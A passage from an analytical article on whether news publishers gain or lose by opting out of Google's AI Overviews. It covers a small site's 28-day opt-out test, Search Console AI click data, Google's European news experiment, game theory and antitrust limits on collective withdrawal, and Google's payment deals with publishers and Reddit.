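Google sometimes puts the Top Stories box, an old search feature, inside an AI Overview. For a breaking story, the box may be the most valuable place on the page. If the opt-out removes a publisher from everything inside an AI Overview, it would also remove the publisher from that box.

John Shehata, chief executive of NewzDash, raised the concern in the summer, when he said that opting out "will likely remove publishers from Top Stories inside AI Overviews". Search Engine Journal pointed out that this was his interpretation and that Google hadn't confirmed it. Wilson-Beales wrote in December that Google still hadn't confirmed it.

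Google's published rules don't make clear whether the newspaper would keep its place in the box if it opted out. Links to an excluded site don't appear in AI features, which suggests that it would lose its place. But Google also says the control doesn't affect other parts of Search, and Top Stories has long been one of those parts.

Among trending news results that had a Top Stories box, NewzDash found the box inside an AI Overview in 15.5% of American results and 17.46% of British ones. Shehata's summary, "nearly 1 in 6 U.S. trending news queries", makes the pattern sound more common because it leaves out that condition. NewzDash didn't publish its sample sizes or dates with the figures, but Kyle Sutton, who runs search strategy at The Washington Post, said he was seeing the same thing more often.

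NewzDash also found that Google didn't show a separate Top Stories box on the same page. If Shehata is right, a publisher that opts out would lose its only chance of a Top Stories place on about one in six of those results. That loss would matter to a site that depends on breaking news, but would matter little to a recipe site.

### A site that opted out for 28 days

The best public test of the opt-out comes from one small site. In *We Opted Out of Google AI Search*, Shepard (2026) described excluding the site from Google's AI features for 28 days and then restoring it. Google didn't yet report clicks from AI features, so Shepard estimated them by comparing the site's total clicks from Google during and outside the opt-out.

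The site disappeared from AI answers within an hour. It had been getting 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day, about 10% of all its impressions in Google, and these fell to zero. They returned almost as fast when Shepard opted back in. In one example search, the site stayed first in the ordinary results after it left the AI answer. This fits Google's promise about ranking, though it is only one search.

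Shepard estimated that the AI links had a click-through rate of about 0.9%, compared with about 0.4% for the site in Google overall. By that estimate, the AI links accounted for a tenth of the site's impressions and about 21% of its clicks.

Putting the site back made the test more reliable. If Shepard had only compared the weeks before and after opting out, a gradual fall in interest could have looked like the effect of leaving, but such a fall would be unlikely to reverse on the day the site returned. The test had no comparison site, and one busy or quiet week could still have moved the result.

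The click counts are also very small. At a click-through rate of 0.9%, the AI links brought in five to nine clicks a day, out of roughly 30. Shepard put the likely range for that rate at 0.7% to 1.1%, which would make AI's share of clicks about 16% to 26%.

Shepard also reported that the site's ordinary results got about 2.3% more clicks while it was in the AI features. The suggested reason is that people trust a site more when they see it twice on the same page. If so, a site that opts out loses some ordinary clicks as well as all its AI clicks. Including this "halo effect" brought Shepard's estimate of AI's contribution to 23%.

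The halo effect is much less certain than the 21%. It amounts to about 15 clicks out of the roughly 650 ordinary clicks this site would have had over the 28 days, and a total of that size typically varies by about 25 through chance alone. Shepard found the effect strongest on the pages that appeared most in AI answers, as one would expect if it were real. But those pages would also have lost the most AI clicks, and Search Console combined both kinds of loss in one total.

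Shepard warned readers not to assume that the results apply to other sites. Shepard had worked hard to get this one cited in AI answers, so it may have had more to lose than most. It also isn't a news site. A newspaper gets many of its clicks from breaking stories and would also have to consider Top Stories and Discover.

As a rough illustration, suppose AI features also supplied 21% of People Inc.'s visits from Google. Opting out would then put about 4% of its total visits at risk, compared with 21% under a full block. Scaled from the earlier estimate for a full block, the opt-out would cost the company between $2 million and $6 million a quarter. People Inc.'s real share could easily be half or double Shepard's, but the opt-out would still cost far less than a block.

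### The click data of 1 December

When Google started testing the opt-out in June, it gave site owners a separate report that counted their impressions in AI features but not their clicks. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) listed breakdowns by page, country, device and date. A newspaper could see, for example, that Google had shown its links 100,000 times in AI answers, but not whether anyone had followed them.

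On 1 December Google began adding clicks and click-through rates for sites worldwide, not only those in the UK. Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, reported that Google also added "query groups", which sort searches into broad topics. Google withholds the individual searches to protect privacy, because so many of them are unique.

Google says that half of sites with daily AI impressions do better there than in Search overall. In the ten-site check that Southern reported, the combined rate was less than half the web rate. Both can be true, though they seem to conflict.

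The first is that Google counted sites, while the check combined their clicks. Suppose a small recipe site gets 40 clicks from 1,000 AI impressions, a rate of 4%, and a large news site gets 500 clicks from 100,000, a rate of 0.5%. Both sites have a 2% rate in Search overall. Half the sites do better in AI features than in Search overall, as Google says. Together, though, they get 540 clicks from 101,000 AI impressions, or about 0.5%, which is about a quarter of their overall rate.

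One large site can strongly affect a group's combined click rate. Schwartz examined about ten sites that together had about 165 million AI impressions and 250,000 clicks, a rate of 0.15%. Individual rates ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. A single site accounted for 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks, so its rate was about 0.11%. Without that site, the combined rate would rise from 0.15% to about 0.66%.

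Schwartz also asked search specialists whether their rate was higher or lower in AI features. Somewhat more of them said lower than higher, which is close to the even split Google described. Google's claim that half of sites did better in AI features means that the other half did no better, and it doesn't include the size of the difference for either half.

The second reason is the mix of pages. Southern (2026) found in *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages* that AI features had a lower click-through rate than regular results across whole sites, but a higher one when comparing the same pages, except for homepages.

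This sounds contradictory, but it can happen when homepages get a lot of clicks in ordinary results and seldom appear in AI answers. Someone who types a newspaper's name into Google usually wants to go there, so the homepage has a very high rate. In this invented example, the newspaper's articles do better in AI features and the site as a whole does much worse:

| | Ordinary impressions | Ordinary clicks | Ordinary rate | AI impressions | AI clicks | AI rate |
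|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homepage | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Articles | 90,000 | 900 | 1% | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5% |
| Whole site | 100,000 | 4,900 | 4.9% | 10,100 | 160 | 1.6% |

The row for articles is more useful than the total to a newspaper deciding whether to leave AI features, because people searching for the newspaper by name will mostly find it anyway. Southern's result is therefore fairly good news for Google, but it's weaker than it looks. Google counts an AI link only once it comes into view, and the same article may appear for quite different searches in the two kinds of result.

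Site owners can misread the reports in other ways. Google's main report also includes AI clicks and impressions, so "Search overall" covers more than ordinary results. On Shepard's estimates, an overall rate of 0.4% means about 0.34% for ordinary results alone. According to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, two links to the same site in one AI feature count as one impression in the site's total but separately in the list of pages. A newspaper that adds up the list will get a larger number than the total.

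For the publishers Wilson-Beales examined, AI features in Search typically brought in a noticeable minority of clicks from web search. AI impressions rose on every site between the two periods compared, but the click-through rate fell on most of them. On two sites, recent articles had a higher click-through rate than old ones, but this was also true in ordinary results, so it probably reflects interest in fresh news more than anything about AI.

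### Clicks at stake and clicks lost

A publisher can now add up its AI clicks to see how much traffic opting out would put at risk. Wilson-Beales cautioned that it wouldn't lose all of that traffic, because some of those readers would reach the site through its ordinary listing instead.

Suppose the newspaper gets 1,000 clicks a month from AI answers. If it opts out and 300 of those readers scroll down and click its ordinary link instead, it loses 700 clicks a month rather than 1,000. If Shepard's halo effect is real, it also loses a few ordinary clicks.

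Shepard's 21% is closer to a measure of clicks lost. It came from the change in the site's total, so it excludes readers who switched to an ordinary link. The number of clicks on AI links could therefore have been higher. Shepard could now check this by comparing the estimate with the clicks reported in Search Console.

Neither number includes the readers publishers complain most about losing, those who read the AI answer and never visit the site. If AI answers kept 3,000 people a month from opening the newspaper's articles, the 1,000 clicks would not include them.

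Search Console can't identify the visits that the newspaper loses to AI Overviews. If an AI Overview links to the newspaper and the driver leaves without clicking, Search Console records one impression and no click, just as it would for somebody who would never have clicked on any result. If Google cites only the local radio station, the search doesn't appear in the newspaper's AI report, even if the driver would otherwise have opened the newspaper's article.

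That second gap may be the larger one. In Seer Interactive's data, brands got the fewest clicks when an AI Overview appeared without linking to them. A publisher that opts out is in that position on every search with an AI Overview. Seer's comparison probably exaggerates the loss of clicks, but it still suggests that opting out is more likely to lose readers than to win them back.

A publisher that opts out might win back some readers if nobody else has its story. When only the newspaper has investigated why the bridge failed, Google may have nothing else to write an answer from, and readers would have to open the article. This works only until other sites summarise the investigation. The council and the radio station will have published the same facts about the closure itself within minutes. Google warns site owners on its help page that content from other sites will remain in AI features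 and may resemble theirs.

### Who has opted out?

No large news publisher seems to have announced that it has used the opt-out. This is weaker evidence of non-use than the lack of news about full blocks, because publishers set the opt-out in a private Search Console account. Outsiders would have to notice that Google had stopped citing a site, and they could easily miss a few withdrawals by smaller publishers. The CMA will probably learn more from Google's compliance reports.

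The publishers who have spoken about the opt-out were mostly waiting for click data. Chris Dicker, chief executive of Candr Media, which owns the product review site Trusted Reviews, said "everyone is holding off", Abu-Fadel reported. He didn't think publishers would switch off a large part of their activity without knowing how much traffic it brought in. He also expected them to avoid experiments around Black Friday, when review sites earn a lot from shoppers. Google released the data four days after Black Friday.

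Carly Steven, who runs ecommerce and commercial editorial at the Daily Mail, was cautious for a different reason. She said it still mattered to be "on the surfaces where users are", which is an argument about visibility as much as clicks. Josh Muncke said The Economist hadn't tested the controls and wanted to make "more structured, data-driven calls".

Some publishers may not be free to opt out. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, reported in July that new deals with Google prevent publishers from opting out of AI indexing, though this presumably affects only those that sign them. The headline came from a Press Gazette event, and a word as strong as "travesty" suggests that some people in the industry already expected few publishers to opt out.

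Outside observers expected the opt-out to achieve little. Rahul Jain, chief executive of Noble, which sells services that help brands appear in AI answers, argued that it would hurt most publishers more than it helped, because they would be leaving the place where people were looking. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, who wanted a stronger remedy and had proposed compulsory licensing to the CMA, argued in a paper that an opt-out wouldn't protect publishers' businesses or give them a meaningful choice.

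Google has also been giving publishers reasons to stay. It has made links in AI answers more prominent and added carousels of timely articles, and it says use of its preferred-sources feature has grown sevenfold this year. Buttle thinks Google is trying to send just enough traffic to keep publishers supplying their work without payment.

The click data has removed the most common reason for waiting, but it shows only the clicks at stake. A publisher needs its own test to find out what it would lose by opting out. It could run a rough test now by opting out a single directory, such as its recipes, and comparing it with a similar section that stays in. A better test will become possible in March 2027, when Google has to let publishers in the UK withhold individual pages. A publisher could then exclude a random half of its articles for a month and compare their total clicks from British readers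 with those of the other half. With thousands of articles, chance would affect the result much less than it did for Shepard's site. But AI answers would still appear in searches for both halves, so even this test couldn't measure how many readers the publisher had lost to them.

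## How much bargaining power do publishers have?

Most news publishers have little bargaining power over Google on their own, because Google can usually replace one publisher's article with another's. They might have more if they left Google together. But each publisher would be tempted to stay and pick up the others' readers, and competition law makes it risky for them to agree to leave as a group.

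Publishers also want different things. Reed wants USA Today Co. to get a licence fee. In Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*, Dicker of Candr Media asked for separate control over each AI feature. Others mainly want more links, which are worth most to a site that earns money from every visit. Google can therefore satisfy some publishers with controls or links without paying those that want a fee.

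### What Google lost without European news

In the winter of 2024–25, Google ran an experiment to measure how much money it makes from news. It removed 13,409 European press sites from Search, Discover and Google News for 1% of users in eight EU countries, including Italy, Spain and Poland, while another 1% saw the usual results (Liu, 2025, *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content*). Google left out France after a Paris court ordered it to halt the experiment there.

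The test ran for 11 weeks. These are the differences between the two groups in the last four:

| Measure | Change without European news | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users of web search | −0.77% | −0.97% to −0.58% |
| Daily users of Discover | −5.47% | −5.77% to −5.16% |
| Advertising revenue from Search | +0.02% | −0.48% to +0.52% |
| Advertising revenue from Discover | −2.03% | −3.16% to −0.91% |
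| Advertising revenue from all Google services, weighted by profit margin | −0.03% | −0.49% to +0.43% |

During the test, Google lost a few users but no measurable advertising revenue overall. Discover was affected most, and its user numbers were still falling when the test ended, but Liu describes its contribution to Google's revenue as very modest. Google told Press Gazette that under 2% of searches are for news and that it makes no money on the vast majority of those.

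Even a small percentage of Google's revenue is a lot of money for publishers. At the bottom of the confidence interval, Google would lose $480 million a year on every $100 billion of search advertising, eight times what it agreed to pay Reddit in 2024. The true effect is probably much closer to zero, but the test doesn't rule out a loss of that size.

Publishers and their advisers attacked the study, and Maher (2025) collected their objections in *Google news revenue research ‘self serving’, ‘pure propaganda’ say industry experts*. Thomas Höppner, a lawyer who is suing Google on behalf of UK publishers, argued that people kept using Google because its monopoly left them no alternative. That is a fair objection to using the test to measure what news is worth to readers, but it doesn't help publishers much in a negotiation, because Google keeps the revenue whatever the reason people stay.

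Buttle, the consultant who founded SPUR, pointed out that Google hadn't told people it had removed the news, so nobody could decide to search elsewhere in response. Another industry source said users would assume The Times or the Guardian hadn't covered a story. If newspapers really withdrew, they would presumably tell their readers where to find them, and a rival search engine could advertise that it still had the news.

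Buttle also complained that Google counted daily users instead of searches. Someone who cuts back from ten searches a day to seven still counts as one daily user. However, the revenue figures would reflect any advertising income Google lost from those three searches.

The test also left non-European news in place. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site based in Argentina, was among the five sites that gained the most clicks, along with YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia and Pinterest. If publishers everywhere withdrew, Google would have fewer substitutes.

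Google later noted in Liu's *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (2025) that Coalfire, an outside assessor, had confirmed the setup and calculations. That makes a simple error unlikely, but most of the critics objected to the design and to Google's conclusions.

The test's main limitation for the dispute over AI is that it ended in January 2025, before most Europeans had AI Overviews, so it measured the value of news in ordinary search results. Google might need news more when it writes the answers itself, because a wrong answer about a closed bridge is then Google's own mistake. There doesn't seem to be a public test of this.

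### Why publishers don't leave together

Suppose a city has two newspapers, the Herald and the Courier, which cover the same stories. Each earns $10 million a year from its website, including $4 million from visits that come through Google. All the numbers in this example are invented, and it makes these assumptions:

- If only one newspaper blocks Google, it loses the $4 million. Readers worth $3 million switch to the other newspaper.
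- Google pays nothing as long as it can use one newspaper's reporting.
- If both block Google, it soon pays each of them $2 million a year to come back, and their visits return.

| | The Courier stays | The Courier leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **The Herald stays** | $10m each | Herald $13m, Courier $6m |
| **The Herald leaves** | Herald $6m, Courier $13m | $12m each |

If the Courier stays, the Herald earns $10 million by staying and $6 million by leaving. If the Courier leaves, the Herald earns $13 million by staying and $12 million by leaving. So the Herald does better by staying either way, and so does the Courier. They both stay and earn $10 million each, although they would each have earned $12 million if both had left. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

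The result depends on how much the newspapers' coverage overlaps. If the Courier covered mostly different subjects, it might gain only $1 million when the Herald left. It would earn $11 million by staying and $12 million by leaving too, so it would follow. More generally, a publisher does better by following a rival out of Google when Google's payment is larger than what the publisher would gain from the rival's readers by staying.

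But neither newspaper would want to leave Google first, because leaving by itself would still cut its income to $6 million. A publisher that leaves by itself gains only if Google will pay to get it back. For that, the publisher probably needs reporting that Google can't replace and a way to keep other sites from summarising that reporting.

If more publishers left, Google would have fewer sources and more reason to pay, but staying would also be more tempting. Suppose 90 out of 100 such newspapers leave, and three-quarters of their Google income again goes to those that stay. The ten remaining newspapers would gain $270 million, or $27 million each, so the last few publishers would be the hardest to persuade to leave.

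One solution is for publishers to withdraw only if all of them join. Each publisher then chooses between $10 million and $12 million, and none can profit by staying while the others leave.

The newspapers could also coordinate without an agreement by watching each other. The Herald could block Google for a week, at a cost of about $77,000, and unblock it if the Courier didn't follow. In practice, the Herald's traffic might take much longer than a week to recover, so even a short trial could be expensive.

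This assumes that Google would pay. If it replaced the missing news with videos, forums and Wikipedia, as it largely did in the European test, both newspapers would be stuck at about $6 million. Publishers can't be sure what Google would do, so they have another reason to wait for another publisher to block it first.

### The antitrust risk

An all-or-nothing agreement is also the kind most likely to get publishers into legal trouble. News publishers compete for readers and advertisers. In the United States, an agreement between competitors to stop dealing with a company can be an illegal boycott, and an agreement on what to charge it can be illegal price-fixing. A publisher that decides on its own to block Google doesn't run that risk, even if others happen to do the same.

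Outsiders can't always tell the two apart. If several publishers blocked Google in the same week, Google's lawyers would probably want to see their emails. Seb Joseph, an executive editor at Digiday, warned that publishers would have to plan any joint move very carefully to keep it from being used against them.

Digiday's podcast gave the example of the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), a voluntary body that set standards for where advertisers' money went online. After advertisers pulled their spending from the social network X, X sued, accusing them of an illegal boycott. GARM shut down within days, before any court had ruled on its conduct. For a trade body with a small budget, the cost of defending a case may be deterrent enough, and Google can afford a much longer case than most publishers can.

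Trade bodies have safer options. They can lobby for new laws, collect evidence for regulators, and bring complaints, as the five French publishers' groups did in October. SPUR, the AI standards coalition, could agree on a common way to record how often AI systems use an article and let each publisher set its own price. That seems much less risky than discussing a boycott, but GARM also worked on standards, so describing the work as standards-setting offers little protection by itself.

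Publishers can bargain together more safely where a law provides for it. Canada's Online News Act led to a 2023 agreement under which Google has been paying news organisations $100 million through the Canadian Journalism Collective, according to Media in Canada's *Google says news content has minimal impact on ad performance*. In the EU, Google has licensing agreements for news previews that cover more than 4,400 publications in 24 countries, Liu reported. It reached them with individual publishers and with collecting societies, which license work for many publishers.

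The European payments depend partly on how often Google displays a news site and how much advertising revenue Google earns on pages with news previews, according to Google's *Providing more data about news results in the EU*. Publishers therefore get little for articles that appear on pages without adverts, however useful readers find them. Because the payments depend partly on Google's revenue, evidence that news earns Google almost nothing supports low fees, which is why the two sides argued so much about the European test.

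Google pays these publishers even though its own test found no measurable loss without them. This suggests the law gives publishers more bargaining power than the threat to leave does. In the UK, the CMA has said it may also address payment if its new rules don't produce fair terms.

### Reddit's contract

Reddit got a better deal than most publishers, probably because it doesn't have their collective problem. Its users write millions of posts that exist nowhere else, and Reddit alone controls access to them. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year under a 2024 contract that lets Google train its models on those posts. PPC Land reported that Reddit blocked other search engines at the time, which effectively gave Google exclusive access to recent posts.

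The contract was close to ending in July 2026, and by early December neither company seems to have announced the outcome of their renewal talks. Reddit's accounts don't show the outcome either. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, reported that Reddit's revenue from sources other than advertising rose from $43 million in the second quarter to $48 million in the third. That total includes other licensing deals, so the rise could be unrelated to Google.

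At $15 million a quarter, Google's payment would be just under a third of that $48 million but less than 2% of Reddit's total revenue. Reddit can therefore afford to lose the fee, but losing search visitors is a bigger concern. It told shareholders that search referrals had fallen "meaningfully" and that, if the decline continued, its daily audience of 130 million could shrink by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter.

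Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, blamed Google's AI features. He said AI Mode "does not drive traffic", according to Southern (2026), in *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'*. In October Reddit announced that it would start testing a version of the site for logged-in users only. The aims include targeting adverts better and keeping AI companies from scraping posts, according to Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*.

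Reddit's plan falls well short of blocking Google. Rijo (2026) reported in *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years* that Huffman wants people who arrive from search to be able to see the post they clicked on. The homepage will also stay open to visitors who aren't logged in, according to Fischer (2026) in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*.

Still, Reddit could survive a break with Google more easily than a typical news site could. About 60% of its daily visitors in the second quarter were logged out, but logged-in users account for more than 80% of what it earns from its audience. Most news publishers don't have a large group of users who log in every day, so they have less to fall back on if talks fail.

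### What Google pays news publishers

Google has two payment schemes for AI, which press reports sometimes confuse. One is the News AI pilot, a set of commercial deals that Google announced in December 2025. Early partners included The Washington Post, the Guardian and Der Spiegel. According to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026), Google tests features such as AI-written article overviews on the partners' Google News pages and pays them for, among other things, the use of their content to develop AI features.

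The Financial Times announced its own deal with Google in February 2026, covering a series of AI pilot projects, according to PPC Land's *Google says letting publishers skip AI Overviews is a huge engineering challenge*. The newspaper was still arguing to the CMA for stricter rules that year, so publishers can evidently accept money from Google while lobbying against the company.

The Journal reported in July that the programme paid more than 200 publishers. By 15 October, the programme covered 400 publications, according to Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026). It may not have doubled in size, because one publisher can own dozens of publications.

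The pilot builds on News Showcase, which Google launched in 2020 and has used to pay publishers at least $1 billion. Press Gazette described those payments as notionally for visibility on Google News but widely seen as lobbying or a way to win goodwill. If that view is right, publishers' fees have depended partly on how worried Google was about governments.

In June The Information reported on Google's terms for news publishers, relying on one unnamed source, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training*. The source said that publishers who joined the pilot had to give Google broad rights over their content, possibly including AI training. The source also said that Google planned to end the programme that paid publishers an annual fee for appearing in Google News, so those who refused the new terms would eventually lose that fee.

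It's less clear whether publishers who sign can still use the AI opt-out. The summary at the top of Tobitt's July article says they can't, but the article itself, citing the New York Post, says only that Google had reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from the pilot if they opted out of AI Overviews.

Under the first restriction, a publisher has signed away its right to opt out, while under the second it can opt out but loses the money. The contracts aren't public, but the second version has slightly better support. It would also be fairly ordinary for a company to stop paying for content it could no longer use. The CMA forbids Google from penalising publishers for opting out, but its examples concern search results, so it might not treat a lost fee as a penalty.

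The other scheme pays for each publisher's contribution to AI answers. Google has been testing it with roughly 100 digital publishers, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. The amounts vary enormously. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*, reported that:

- several small and mid-sized publishers got about 0.1% of their advertising revenue
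- one early participant was on course for more than $1 million a year
- another had received between $50,000 and $60,000
- some smaller sites had earned less than $1,000 over several months.

A publisher with $10 million in advertising revenue would get $10,000 a year if Google paid it 0.1% of that revenue, which wouldn't cover one reporter's salary. Google shows participants their earnings in Search Console but hasn't explained its formula in detail. Publishers said they couldn't tell what counts as a meaningful contribution, so they can't easily plan around the income or argue that Google has underpaid them.

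Publishers in the test said that subjects with keen readers and little competing coverage, such as anime and gaming, tended to earn more. This fits the two-newspaper example, in which a publisher's bargaining power depends on how easily Google can replace it. A general news site that reports the same announcements as everybody else would do badly in both the test and the example.

Separate deals also make a joint withdrawal less likely. In the example, Google would have to pay $4 million a year in total to bring both newspapers back. It could instead offer the Herald $1 million a year to promise to stay. The Herald would then earn $11 million, which is less than the $12 million it might get by leaving with the Courier, but it wouldn't have to rely on the Courier to leave too. Once the Herald had signed, the Courier could only leave alone, so it would stay without payment.

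Nobody outside Google knows whether it chooses its partners for that reason. It may instead be paying for the publications that its products use most. The effect on the remaining publishers would be much the same either way.

### Just enough traffic

Google can also keep publishers in Search by sending them more readers. Its Preferred Sources feature lets people choose the news outlets they want to see more often in Top Stories. On 27 May 2026 Google extended the feature to AI Overviews and AI Mode.

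Axios and The Straits Times already have buttons on their article pages that ask readers to add them as preferred sources on Google. A publisher that has persuaded thousands of readers to do so would lose the benefit if it blocked Google's crawler, so the feature probably makes well-known publishers less willing to block Google.

The feature is consistent with Buttle's view, reported by Abu-Fadel, that Google sends publishers just enough traffic to keep them supplying their work without payment. Google could also have built it to satisfy regulators, or because it had found that users like to see sources.

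Whatever Google intends, it may not need to send publishers much traffic to keep them from blocking its crawler. Suppose the income that each newspaper in the example gets from Google visits falls from $4 million a year to $1 million. A newspaper that blocked Google on its own would still lose another $1 million. A publisher deciding whether to block compares what it gets from Google now with what it would get after a block, so the visits it has already lost don't affect the decision.

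Publishers that earn less will eventually employ fewer reporters, which would leave Google with less reporting to use in its answers. This could become a serious problem for Google in local news, where one newspaper may be the only source. But the newspaper would be harmed years before Google, so the risk to Google gives it little bargaining power.
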